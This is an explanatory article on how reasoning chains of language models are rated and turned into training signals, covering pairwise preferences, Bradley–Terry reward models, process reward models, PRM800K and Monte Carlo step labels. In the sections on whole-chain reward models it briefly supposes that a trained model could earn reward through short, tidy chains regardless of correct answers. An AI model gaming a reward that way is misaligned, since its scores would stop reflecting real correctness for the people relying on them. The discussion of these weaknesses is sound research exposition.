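# Evaluating reasoning chains: pairwise preferences versus step-level feedback

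## What exactly is judged when a chain of reasoning is rated?

A large language model given a maths problem usually writes out some working before it gives the answer. This working, called a reasoning chain, is a sequence of steps that leads to the answer. Each step is normally a line or a sentence. Researchers rate these chains to measure how well a model reasons, and use the ratings in training to improve its reasoning.

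A rater can read two chains of reasoning for the same problem and choose the better one, which gives a pairwise preference. A rater can also go through a single chain and label each step, for example as correct or incorrect. Alternatively, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key, without anyone reading the reasoning.

Most published scores depend on checking final answers against a key, which takes little effort. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note that developers routinely report reasoning ability as the share of right answers, but object that this share does little to explain why a model succeeds or fails. A right answer can come from memory. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the term "appeal to ignorance" in its training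 texts can recall the answer without working it out.

### Steps and reward models

Rating individual steps requires a rule for where each step begins and ends. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and counted each line of the model's output as a step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and trained the model to start each step on a new line. Line breaks are a crude rule. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that they make the size of a step depend on how the model's training texts happened to be laid out. Uesato and colleagues print one chain that they would have passed but a rater marked as wrong because of an empty line before the answer. According to *Enhancing Large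 Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), some later methods merge neighbouring steps or use the model's own confidence to decide where to divide the chain.

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers usually gather a limited number and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score any number of chains. Its simplest use is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N chains for one problem and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues chose from up to 1,860 chains per problem. Uesato and colleagues chose from 96, using a variant that first adds up the scores of all chains that agree on an answer.

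The other use is reinforcement learning. The language model writes chains, each chain receives a score, and further training makes high-scoring chains more likely. The score can come from a reward model or an answer key.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether each chain's final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels and scores every step. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues also scores every step, but its training gave all the steps in a chain the same label. If four sound steps were followed by a fatal error, all five were labelled incorrect. Their PRM instead learned whether the steps so far were correct. Liu and colleagues use "ORM" more broadly, for any reward model that scores a whole response, including those that learn from preferences. A preference need not depend on the final answer at all, so this broader usage gives two quite different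 signals the same name.

### Four choices

Anyone who sets up a rating scheme makes four choices: the unit, the form of the judgement, the criterion and the judge.

A rater can judge the whole chain or a single step. A first-error label falls in between, since the rater reads the chain from the top but names only the first wrong step, or states that there is none. Uesato and colleagues derived their step labels this way, counting every step before the first major mistake as correct and every step from that mistake onwards as incorrect.

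A judgment can take the form of a comparison or a score. The coarsest score is correct or incorrect. Lightman and colleagues allowed a third mark, neutral, for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. An absolute rating, which scores one response on its own, often uses a longer scale. The grading instructions in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) call for four scores from 1 to 5, for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. A chain with minor factual errors gets a 4 for factuality, and one with several errors gets a 2.

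Criteria cause the most confusion because papers use the same words for different things. Lee and Hockenmaier sort them into four groups. A step is grounded if it fits the facts given in the question, and valid if it contains no error of inference or calculation. It is coherent if earlier steps supply what it relies on, so a line that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent when nothing before it explains the 42. It has utility if it helps to reach the right answer. A step can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, a true statement may not help to reach the answer, and a chain can reach the right answer even though one of its steps is false. Coherence is the closest of the four to what a teacher would call clarity, and it is also the most subjective. Lee and Hockenmaier mention two sets of annotations that disagree on whether an explanation needs the line "A part of something is present in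 that something".

Liu and colleagues distinguish step labels that rate whether a step is correct in itself from those that rate how much it can be expected to contribute to the right answer. One label of the second kind is the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. Estimating that chance requires an answer key but no human reader.

The judge can be a person, another language model or an automatic check. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so a program can compare them character by character. Uesato and colleagues had no equally reliable program for checking the intermediate steps, so they used human raters. Judges also differ in what they know. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) distinguish supervision with access to the correct answer from supervision that can only check the reasoning's internal logic. The raters for Uesato and colleagues had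 a reference solution, which presumably made their job much easier than rating chains for an unsolved problem.

The familiar contrast between pairwise preferences and step-level feedback changes two of the four choices at once:

| Contrast | Unit | Form | Criterion | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference → step label | whole chain → single step | comparison → score | can stay the same | can stay the same |
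| Outcome supervision → process supervision | can stay the same | can stay the same | right result → sound steps | can stay the same |

If step labels outperform preferences in an experiment, the reason may be that they judge individual steps instead of whole chains, or that they score each item on its own instead of comparing two. Telling which would require varying these two features separately.

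Outcome and process supervision differ in the criterion they use. Outcome supervision is feedback that depends only on the final result, and process supervision is feedback on the steps that lead to it. In practice, the unit being judged and the judge tend to differ too, because programs can check answers while people have to read steps. Other combinations are possible, though. Reppert and colleagues describe outcome training in which the reward model imitates human pairwise comparisons. A rater could also compare two chains for the soundness of their steps, or compare two candidates for the next step. A single step can even have a label that depends only on outcomes, such as the chance of reaching the right answer from that step.

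### The face-mask problem

Uesato and colleagues give a short word problem on which the methods differ. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days?

The model's first step is correct: three outings times two masks makes six masks a day. The second step is garbled. The model writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks" daily and that a single day contains two days, but it still multiplies six by two and gets 12 masks every two days, which is the correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues say they picked this chain because it is bad. The reinforcement learning stage of the model's training used only final answers, so it did nothing to discourage the nonsense in the second step.

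A final-answer check compares the chain's answer, 12, with the correct answer, also 12, and records a success. An ORM trained on such checks will learn to rate this chain as good. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own ORM.

A pairwise preference needs a second chain. Suppose a rival chain has the same first step and then multiplies six masks a day by two days. A careful rater prefers the rival, and the dataset gains one entry: rival over original. Nobody can tell from that entry that the original contains an error, let alone where. The rater might have liked the rival's English better. Now suppose that the rival sets up the sum properly but works out 6 × 2 as 14. A rater who cares about the answer takes the chain with two days in a day, while a rater who cares about whether the method makes sense takes the rival. The instructions decide, and the entry has the same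 form in both cases. (The usual way of turning such entries into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, works only with the difference between the two chains.)

The first-error label for the original chain is "step 2". Uesato and colleagues told their raters to count a step as a major mistake if it expresses something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it before reaching the correct solution. Step 2 meets only the first criterion, since the chain still reached 12. Under their labelling rule, step 1 is correct, while step 2 and the closing line with the answer are both incorrect, even though the answer is right. A label for the chance of success would probably favour step 2, because the model is almost certain to answer correctly once that step has produced 12.

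A trace error is a wrong step in a chain whose final answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues define the trace error rate as the share of correctly answered problems whose chain contains at least one such error. They leave out wrongly answered problems because checking the final answer already catches those. Trace errors can be very common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a rate of 51.8% on olympiad-level questions from ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. That figure describes models from before 2025, but in 2026 Nwadike and colleagues were still objecting to scoring final answers alone.

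All of these judgements concern the text of the chain. Whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness. Another chain from Uesato and colleagues concludes that a leaking boat has taken on 1.6 litres of water, then gives the correct final answer, 16. The step that arrives at 1.6 can hardly have produced that answer. A rater can mark the faulty steps in such a chain but can't see where the right answer came from.

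### Agreement between raters

The obvious way to check the quality of human judgements is to have two people judge the same material and measure their raw agreement, the share of cases in which they give the same judgement. Raw agreement makes raters look more reliable than they are whenever one label is much more common than the other, as "correct" often is among steps.

Take 100 steps. Each of two raters calls 90 of them correct, and the two agree on 86. That sounds respectable. But suppose they had labelled at random, each using "correct" nine times out of ten. Both would say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the steps and "incorrect" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the room above chance the raters fill:

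κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The 0.22 comes from two raters who both passed 83 steps, both rejected 3, and split on the other 14. Each rater rejected ten steps, but only three of those were the same. If each had called half of the steps correct, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

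In Uesato and colleagues' study, two raters agreed 87% of the time when they judged whether a whole chain with a right final answer was correct, but kappa was only 0.34. When raters marked the first wrong step in the training data, they agreed 92% of the time and kappa was 0.915. The raw figures are close, and chance agreement accounts for most of the gap between the kappas. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 80% for the yes-or-no judgement and at most a little over 10% for the first-error label, since two people who pick steps at random rarely pick the same one. The material also differed, and Uesato and colleagues think errors are harder to pin down when the final answer is right. They had also already removed unreliable raters based on the same training problems, which raises the 0.915 slightly.

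Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, but it also works with any number of raters and when raters skip items. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, which suits absolute ratings. For the 100 steps in the worked case, alpha is 0.23, almost the same as kappa. Social scientists commonly require an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. A high alpha doesn't prove that the raters are right, since two people can miss the same error.

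Raters who must pick between two chains shown in random order will agree on about half of the pairs by chance. Two raters who agree on 75% of pairs therefore have a kappa of 0.5, more than twice the value for the two who agreed on 86% of steps.

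## How does a choice between two explanations become a training signal?

When a rater picks the better of two chains, the dataset gains one record containing the problem, the winner and the loser. A reward model, though, has to give a single chain a numerical score. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, provides a way to turn the choices into scores. It assumes that raters will probably choose the better chain, and finds the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

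### From choices to scores

Give every chain a positive strength, s. Bradley and Terry assumed that chain A beats chain B with odds of s(A) to s(B):

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Under the model, a chain with three times its rival's strength should be preferred in three comparisons out of four. If raters favour A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they favour A over C by 6 to 1, though real raters may not behave this way.

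A strength has to be positive, but a neural network can output any number. The usual fix is to let the network output a score r and to define the strength as exp(r), the number e raised to the power r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

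Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made become more probable. The loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the rater had picked the other chain, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17.

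The slope of the loss determines how strongly each record raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. In this example, the size of the slope is 0.31. In general, it equals one minus the probability that the network assigns to the rater's choice, so it shrinks as the network learns the pair. When the winner's score is 3 higher than the loser's, it is only 0.05. The pairs that the network gets wrong have the strongest effect, and some of those will be pairs that the rater misjudged.

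Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the push stay the same.

Paul Christiano and colleagues used this loss in 2017 to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to train language models to write summaries. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default for training reward models on preferences.

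### What the scores leave out

Both chains in a pair answer the same problem, so adding 5 to the score of every chain for one problem and subtracting 3 from the score of every chain for another would leave the total loss unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, the loss constrains only relative differences. If a chain for one problem scores 2 and a chain for another scores 1, the training data gives no basis for concluding that the first chain is better reasoned.

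This does no harm in best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same problem. It is a problem for anyone who needs a cut-off, for example to withhold an answer when even the best chain is poor. An ORM trained on right and wrong answers estimates the probability that a chain is right, so scores of 0.1 and 0.2 suggest that both chains are wrong. The same scores from a Bradley–Terry model don't indicate whether either chain is right.

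When a rater has to choose between two chains, one wins even if both are wrong. Suppose that one solution to the face-mask problem arrives at 14 masks and another at 10, when the answer is 12. The rater will choose the one that reads better or goes wrong later, and training will raise its score. The record of that choice looks the same as one from a pair of correct chains. Similarly, when both chains are excellent, one still has to lose, and training will lower its score. An interface can let raters answer "both bad", but the formula can't use that answer.

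The model also can't represent preferences that go in a circle. Raters might prefer A to B because A is clearer, B to C because B checks its result, and C to A because C is half the length. Each choice is reasonable, but no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If the three preferences are equally common, the network minimizes its loss by giving all three chains the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance of either chain being preferred in every pair, with a loss of 0.69 each time.

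Finally, a choice doesn't record how much better the winner was. Having several people judge the same pair recovers some of that information. If seven out of ten prefer A, the loss is lowest at a score difference of ln(7/3), about 0.85. But that difference depends on how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as how much the chains differ in quality. A small improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger difference than a serious error that only half the raters catch.

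### Which explanations people preferred

The loss takes the raters' choices as given, so a reward model can only be as useful as the qualities those choices favour. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) made an early study of which qualities raters favour in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a question and its correct answer and had it write an explanation. These explanations were short justifications of a known answer, not chains that work towards one, so they are an imperfect guide to preferences over reasoning.

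The rival explanations came from three datasets written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Two of them, CoS-E and ECQA, contain explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. ECQA also includes explanations of why the other options are wrong. The third, e-SNLI, contains explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each comparison covered 250 items, and three raters judged each item. Raters had to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, and they could declare a tie.

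One question was about what results from applying for a job, and its answer was "being employed". The CoS-E explanation was "being employed applying for job", and GPT-3's was "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome". All three raters preferred GPT-3's explanation, although it adds almost nothing to the answer.

GPT-3 needed examples of explanations in its prompt, and their quality mattered a great deal. Wiegreffe and colleagues first used examples from the datasets, then wrote their own, and later added a filter that chose the best of five GPT-3 explanations. Each cell below gives the percentage of judgements that favoured GPT-3, then the percentage that favoured the crowdworker, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets. The remaining judgements were ties.

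| Crowdworkers' dataset | Examples from the dataset | Researchers' own examples | Own examples plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 v 20.3 (0.5) | 78.9 v 7.2 (0.5) | 93.5 v 2.9 (0.25) |
| ECQA | 34.4 v 52.7 (0.2) | 45.7 v 44.5 (0.4) | 70.1 v 19.9 (0.05) |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 v 63.6 (0.3) | 40.7 v 49.6 (0.2) | 43.2 v 49.9 (0.14) |

Alpha was between 0.2 and 0.5 before filtering, well below the usual minimum of 0.667, and even lower afterwards. Part of the drop may come from lopsided results, which raise the agreement expected by chance. But an alpha of 0.05 against ECQA means raters agreed on individual items barely more often than chance would predict. The 70.1% can still be a fair summary of 750 judgements, because random disagreements tend to average out. A reward model, however, would have to learn from the individual judgements, which carry very little signal.

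A high win rate also doesn't mean the explanations were good. Given the researchers' own examples, GPT-3 beat CoS-E in 78.9% of judgements, but all three raters called GPT-3's explanation acceptable for only 46.3% of the everyday questions. CoS-E was a weak baseline, with many ungrammatical entries.

### What made an explanation acceptable

To find out what raters valued, Wiegreffe and colleagues also collected absolute ratings of seven attributes. Raters judged whether an explanation was factual and grammatical, and whether it was general enough for them to judge its truth without more context. They then saw the question and judged whether the explanation added new information, whether that information supported the answer, and whether there was enough of it. The seventh attribute was overall acceptability.

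Wiegreffe and colleagues then measured how closely acceptability followed each of the other attributes, using a rank correlation on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Attribute | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 |
| Generality | 0.25 |
| Support for the answer | 0.22 |
| Factuality | 0.17 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 |
| New information | 0.05 |

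The correlation of 0.05 probably exaggerates how little raters care about new information compared with good grammar. In four of the five sets of explanations behind these correlations, alpha for new information was 0.09 or lower, so raters hardly agreed on which explanations contained any. Ratings that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. The correlations also concern acceptability, so they are only indirect evidence about which explanation raters would choose in a comparison.

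The filter gives another reason for doubt, because Wiegreffe and colleagues trained it on yes-or-no judgements and used pairwise preferences only to test the result. They had GPT-3 write five explanations per question and asked three raters to mark each one as acceptable or not. They then trained T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to predict those answers.

On everyday questions, the filter chose an explanation that all three raters accepted 59.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for random choice and 52.0% for choosing the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. A perfect filter would have reached 82.0%, because for the remaining questions all three raters accepted none of the five explanations. On the sentence pairs from e-SNLI, the filter reached 38.7%, and a perfect filter would have reached 52.4%.

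When the filter replaced GPT-3's default explanation of an everyday question, the average rating for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the rating for grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. This suggests that acceptability is not mostly about grammar. But a version of the filter without access to the question or answer still reached 47.3%, more than half of the full filter's gain over random choice, so much of what raters accepted or rejected was visible in the wording alone.

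An explanation's acceptability rating was also a poor guide to whether GPT-3 could answer the question. Without the answer in its prompt, GPT-3 got only 50.8% of the everyday questions right. Its explanations received the same average acceptability rating, 0.5, for the questions it missed as for those it got right.

The training signal also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had nine language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, choose the stronger of two arguments on a controversial topic and explain the choice. Three crowdworkers then voted on which explanation was more persuasive, rather than which was better in general. The feature that most influenced their votes was whether an explanation argued against the rejected option. A reward model trained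 on those votes would presumably learn to favour such arguments. That may be useful in a debate, where no answer key exists, but on a maths problem a persuasive explanation can support a wrong answer.

### Reward models for whole chains

Unlike GPT-3's one-sentence explanations, the reasoning chains of current models can run to thousands of words and include false starts, checks and changes of plan. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of such chains. They took 64,000 maths and science problems with known answers, sampled four chains per problem from each of seven open models, and discarded every chain with a wrong final answer.

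Discarding wrong answers avoids the dilemma from the face-mask problem, in which one explanation has sound reasoning but a wrong answer and the other has flawed reasoning but the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that such pairs confused their judge, because the correctness of the answer could outweigh the quality of the reasoning. If both answers are right, the judge has only the reasoning to compare.

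The judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rather than a person. It first worked out which earlier steps each step built on, which produced a map of the chain with its branches and dead ends. From the map it made a summary of the overall structure and extracted the main line of steps that led to the answer. It then compared the two chains on four points:

- whether the overall structure avoids needless branches and repeated checks
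- whether the overall argument is coherent and stays on the problem
- whether individual steps are concise
- whether individual steps are valid and consistent

The judge combined the four verdicts into one preference. It made each comparison three times in each order, because a judge may favour whichever chain comes first. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs with a consistent winner, which left 103,000 training pairs at about five cents each. Two of the four verdicts concern efficiency, so the preferred chain is often the tidier one rather than the one with fewer errors.

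To check the labels, three human experts judged 400 of the pairs. They agreed with the label 90.0% of the time, not counting the pairs they called a tie. This supports the labels, but the consistency rule had already removed the pairs that were hardest to judge.

Zhang and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss settled at about 0.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.74 for the preferred chain. On about 1,500 held-out pairs, the reward model picked the preferred chain 88.6% of the time. Two existing PRMs did so 62.5% and 46.3% of the time. The comparison favours the new model because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels.

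### What the preferences gained

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model in best-of-N selection on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B was right 44.7% of the time with a single chain. When the reward model chose from 16 chains, its accuracy rose to 64.0%.

The gains were smaller for stronger models. On the 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-120B went from 80.0% to 86.7%, while the better of the two PRMs raised it to 84.7%. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times on the year's 30 problems, so the two-point lead over the PRM is three answers out of 150.

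The method's success is surprising because the reward model never saw a chain with a wrong answer during training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better outcomes. A more modest explanation is that models tend to wander, restart and repeat themselves when stuck, so a preference for tidy chains also steers selection away from wrong answers. Both could be true, but if the second explanation accounts for most of the gain, a wrong chain could easily get a high score by being short and confident.

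In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues combined the preference score with a check of the final answer:

reward = v × (1 − α + α × σ(t))

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the reward model's score, and α sets how much that score counts. This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's. With α at 0.2, every chain with a right answer gets a reward between 0.8 and 1, and every chain with a wrong answer gets 0, however tidy it is.

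The formula applies the sigmoid to a single score instead of a difference, so adding a constant to every score now changes the result. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 become 0.77 and 0.60. With 5 added to both, they become 0.998 and 0.996, which almost erases the distinction between the two chains. Zhang and colleagues included a small term in the reward model's training that constrains the average score. They say they did this for numerical stability, but it should also help limit this problem.

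They trained three small models this way and compared them with versions that learned from the final-answer check alone. Average scores rose by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the most, going from 27.9% to 31.8% on a set of science and general reasoning tests.

Raising α, the weight on the preference score, from 0.2 to 0.8 did not help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.0% on maths tests with the answer check alone, 46.0% with α at 0.2, and 43.8% with α at 0.8. At 0.8, a right answer can earn as little as 0.2, so a model may gain more by making its chains tidier than by getting more answers right. This could explain the drop, but so could random variation between training runs.

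Restricting the pairs to right answers requires an answer key when the pairs are built, so it can't be used for an open research question or a legal argument. Raters would have to compare those chains without knowing whether either conclusion is true, and they would again face the trade-off between a good method and a good result.

### Knockout tournaments

Comparisons can also select a chain without any scores. In a knockout tournament, a judge compares two chains at a time and eliminates the loser, so choosing one of 16 chains takes 15 comparisons.

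Comparing every chain with every other would take 120 comparisons. Elaraby and colleagues faced the same growth in the number of pairs when they compared explanations from nine language models, which gave 36 pairs of explanations for each pair of arguments, or 1,080 in total. They sent a random third to human raters. An explanation earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie, so a single unlucky result had a limited effect on its score.

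In a knockout, a single wrong judgement can eliminate the best chain. Suppose that the best of 16 chains wins any single comparison with probability 0.8. It has to win four in a row, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Taking the majority of three independent judgements in each comparison raises this to about 64%, but requires up to 45 judgements. Majority voting would not remove errors that the judges share, such as a bias toward confident prose.

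A knockout tournament also produces a winner when preferences go in a circle, but the winner depends on which chains meet first. With the three earlier chains, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the chain that sits out the first round always wins. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A.

A knockout tournament is unnecessary when the judge is a Bradley–Terry reward model. The model scores each chain separately, so its preferences can't be circular, and the tournament would just select the chain with the highest of the 16 scores. Tournaments make sense when the judge reads both chains together and can spot where they diverge, as a person or a language model can.

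Tournament results can also serve as training pairs for a reward model, but they cover the candidates unevenly. In a 16-chain knockout, the winner appears in four pairs, while the eight chains that lose in the first round appear in only one each.

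## How do marks on single steps become a training signal?

Step labels mark where a chain goes wrong, whereas a preference between two chains records only which chain is better. To supply step labels, someone has to read the chain line by line. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which Lightman and colleagues used to train their reward model. After filtering, it holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 chains, all attempts at competition problems from the MATH dataset.

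### The PRM800K protocol

Raters saw a problem and a chain from a version of GPT-4, and marked the steps in order as positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues define "neutral" in two ways. In the main text of their paper, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral covers ambiguous cases, such as subtly misleading steps. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative.

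The two definitions disagree about ordinary steps. A line that correctly restates the question is positive under the main text but neutral under the appendix, because it makes no progress. A subtly misleading line is neutral under the main text, but the appendix would make it negative because it is hardly reasonable. A line that correctly does four multiplications at once could also be negative under the appendix, because it is hard to check. A label that appears to judge only correctness would then also depend on clarity. The appendix summarizes the instructions raters worked from, so it is presumably the better guide to what the labels mean.

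Lightman and colleagues gave raters the correct final answer but no reference solution. They thought a reference solution would bias raters towards one route to the answer, while the answer alone could help raters notice their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues had earlier given their raters full solutions.

For most of the dataset, raters stopped labelling at the first negative step. A rater following this protocol would probably mark step 1 of the face-mask chain positive and step 2 negative, and would never label the closing line. Uesato and colleagues' rule labels the closing line incorrect too. Stopping early spares raters from judging lines that follow from a false one, where it isn't clear what counts as correct. It also saves work. Without an answer key, a rater has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a chain is right, so marking where it occurs takes almost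 no extra work.

In a more elaborate first phase, Lightman and colleagues had raters judge several alternatives for each next step. Raters could write their own step if all the alternatives were negative. The chain then continued from one of the acceptable steps. Many chains got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made no progress toward a solution, and this phase supplied only about 5% of the labels.

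The second phase ran for ten rounds, and Lightman and colleagues retrained the PRM between rounds. In each round, the language model wrote many chains per problem, the PRM scored them, and raters mostly received the highest-scoring chains with wrong final answers. The PRM must have scored at least one step in each of these chains incorrectly, so labelling them should improve it more than labelling obvious mistakes. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the raters, the researchers estimated that this kind of selection made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen chains.

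The selection skewed the dataset towards chains with wrong final answers. Only 13.2% of the chains in the second phase end in a correct solution, although 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct. Raters therefore seldom saw chains like the face-mask one, in which a faulty step leads to the right answer. A PRM trained on PRM800K has to learn about trace errors mainly from chains that reach a wrong answer.

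Before joining the second phase, each rater labelled 30 test questions, and only raters who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time could continue. Each later round included 10 to 20 more test questions, and the researchers removed raters whose work became too poor. These checks measure how well raters agreed with the researchers, not how well they agreed with each other.

### From step labels to a loss

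A PRM is usually a language model with a small change to its output. It reads the problem and the chain up to the end of a step, and outputs the probability p that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict the label itself as the next token, so they could use ordinary language-model training. They kept all three labels. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found little difference between three labels and two, and with two labels the loss for a chain is:

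loss = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and the sum covers every labelled step.

Suppose a chain's first two steps are correct and its third is wrong, and the PRM gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. The loss terms for the three steps are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, for a total of 0.69. If the third step had been correct, the same output would have given a loss of 1.20 for that step alone.

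The loss is also the negative log of the probability the PRM assigns to the first error being at step 3. The probability that steps 1 and 2 are correct and step 3 is wrong is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.504, and −ln 0.504 is 0.69. So when labelling stops at the first error, training on step labels is the same as training the PRM to predict where the first error is. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) write the objective in this form in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

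Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss fixes the level of the scores as well as the differences between them, so a score of 0.3 means that the step is probably wrong, whatever scores other chains get.

### Combining step scores

Best-of-N selection needs one number per chain, while a PRM gives one per step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. A common alternative is to take the lowest score. The two rules can disagree sharply:

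| Chain | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 0.98, 0.95, 0.60, 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Twelve steps | 0.95 each | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The product gives both chains the same score, although the short one has a clearly doubtful step and the long one has none. The long chain loses its advantage only because it has more steps.

Whether this is a fault depends on what a score of 0.95 means. If each of the twelve steps has a 5% chance of being the first error, the long chain has a 46% chance of containing one, and the product is right. But if 0.95 is the PRM's usual score for a sound step, the product penalizes length. Splitting the same twelve steps into 24, each still scoring 0.95, would lower the product to 0.29 without changing the reasoning. The minimum avoids this but ignores everything except the worst step, so a chain with six doubtful steps can score the same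 as a chain with one.

The choice of rule made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. They tried both the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps first as positive and then as negative, and accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2%, a range of four problems on a 500-problem test. Shao and colleagues use the minimum and cite Lightman and colleagues as the precedent, although Lightman and colleagues used the product by default.

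### Sound steps and promising steps

So far, a good step has meant a sound one, correct given the problem and the steps before it. In much of the later work, a step is good if the right answer can still be reached from it. Researchers often use the term "value model" for a model that predicts whether a step is good in this second sense.

The two properties often coincide, but step 2 of the face-mask chain is unsound and very promising. On hard problems, a step can be sound but unpromising. For example, a student might open a proof with a correct substitution and have almost no chance of finishing it. A step's promise therefore depends on who has to continue from it, while its soundness does not.

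### Monte Carlo labels

Shao and colleagues labelled each step by how likely it was to lead to the correct answer, which requires an answer key but no human reader. They cut the chain off after the step and had a language model, the "completer", finish the solution eight times. A program then compared the eight answers with the key. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by repeated random sampling.

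Suppose six of the eight continuations reach the right answer. The soft label is the share of successes, 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none do, so here it is 1. A step with a single success would also get a hard label of 1, but its soft label would be 0.125.

A wrong step can easily get a high label this way. Nearly every continuation from step 2 of the face-mask chain would end with 12 masks, so its soft label would be close to 1. Completers can also repair mistakes. If a step gives three times two as five, a continuation may go back to the question, recalculate and finish correctly. If one continuation in ten does this, the step has a 34% chance of a hard label of 1 with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight.

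Correct steps can also get low labels. On a hard problem, a completer might succeed only 5% of the time from a correct step. All eight continuations would then fail about 66% of the time, giving the step a hard label of 0. Sampling more continuations reduces this error but increases the chance that one recovers from a wrong step by luck, so that the step is labeled correct.

To check their labels, Shao and colleagues marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. The hard labels became less accurate with more continuations, which the researchers attributed to wrong steps being labeled as good. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew. The test used grade-school problems, where a good completer usually reaches the right answer from a correct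 step, so the 86% is weak evidence of accuracy on harder problems.

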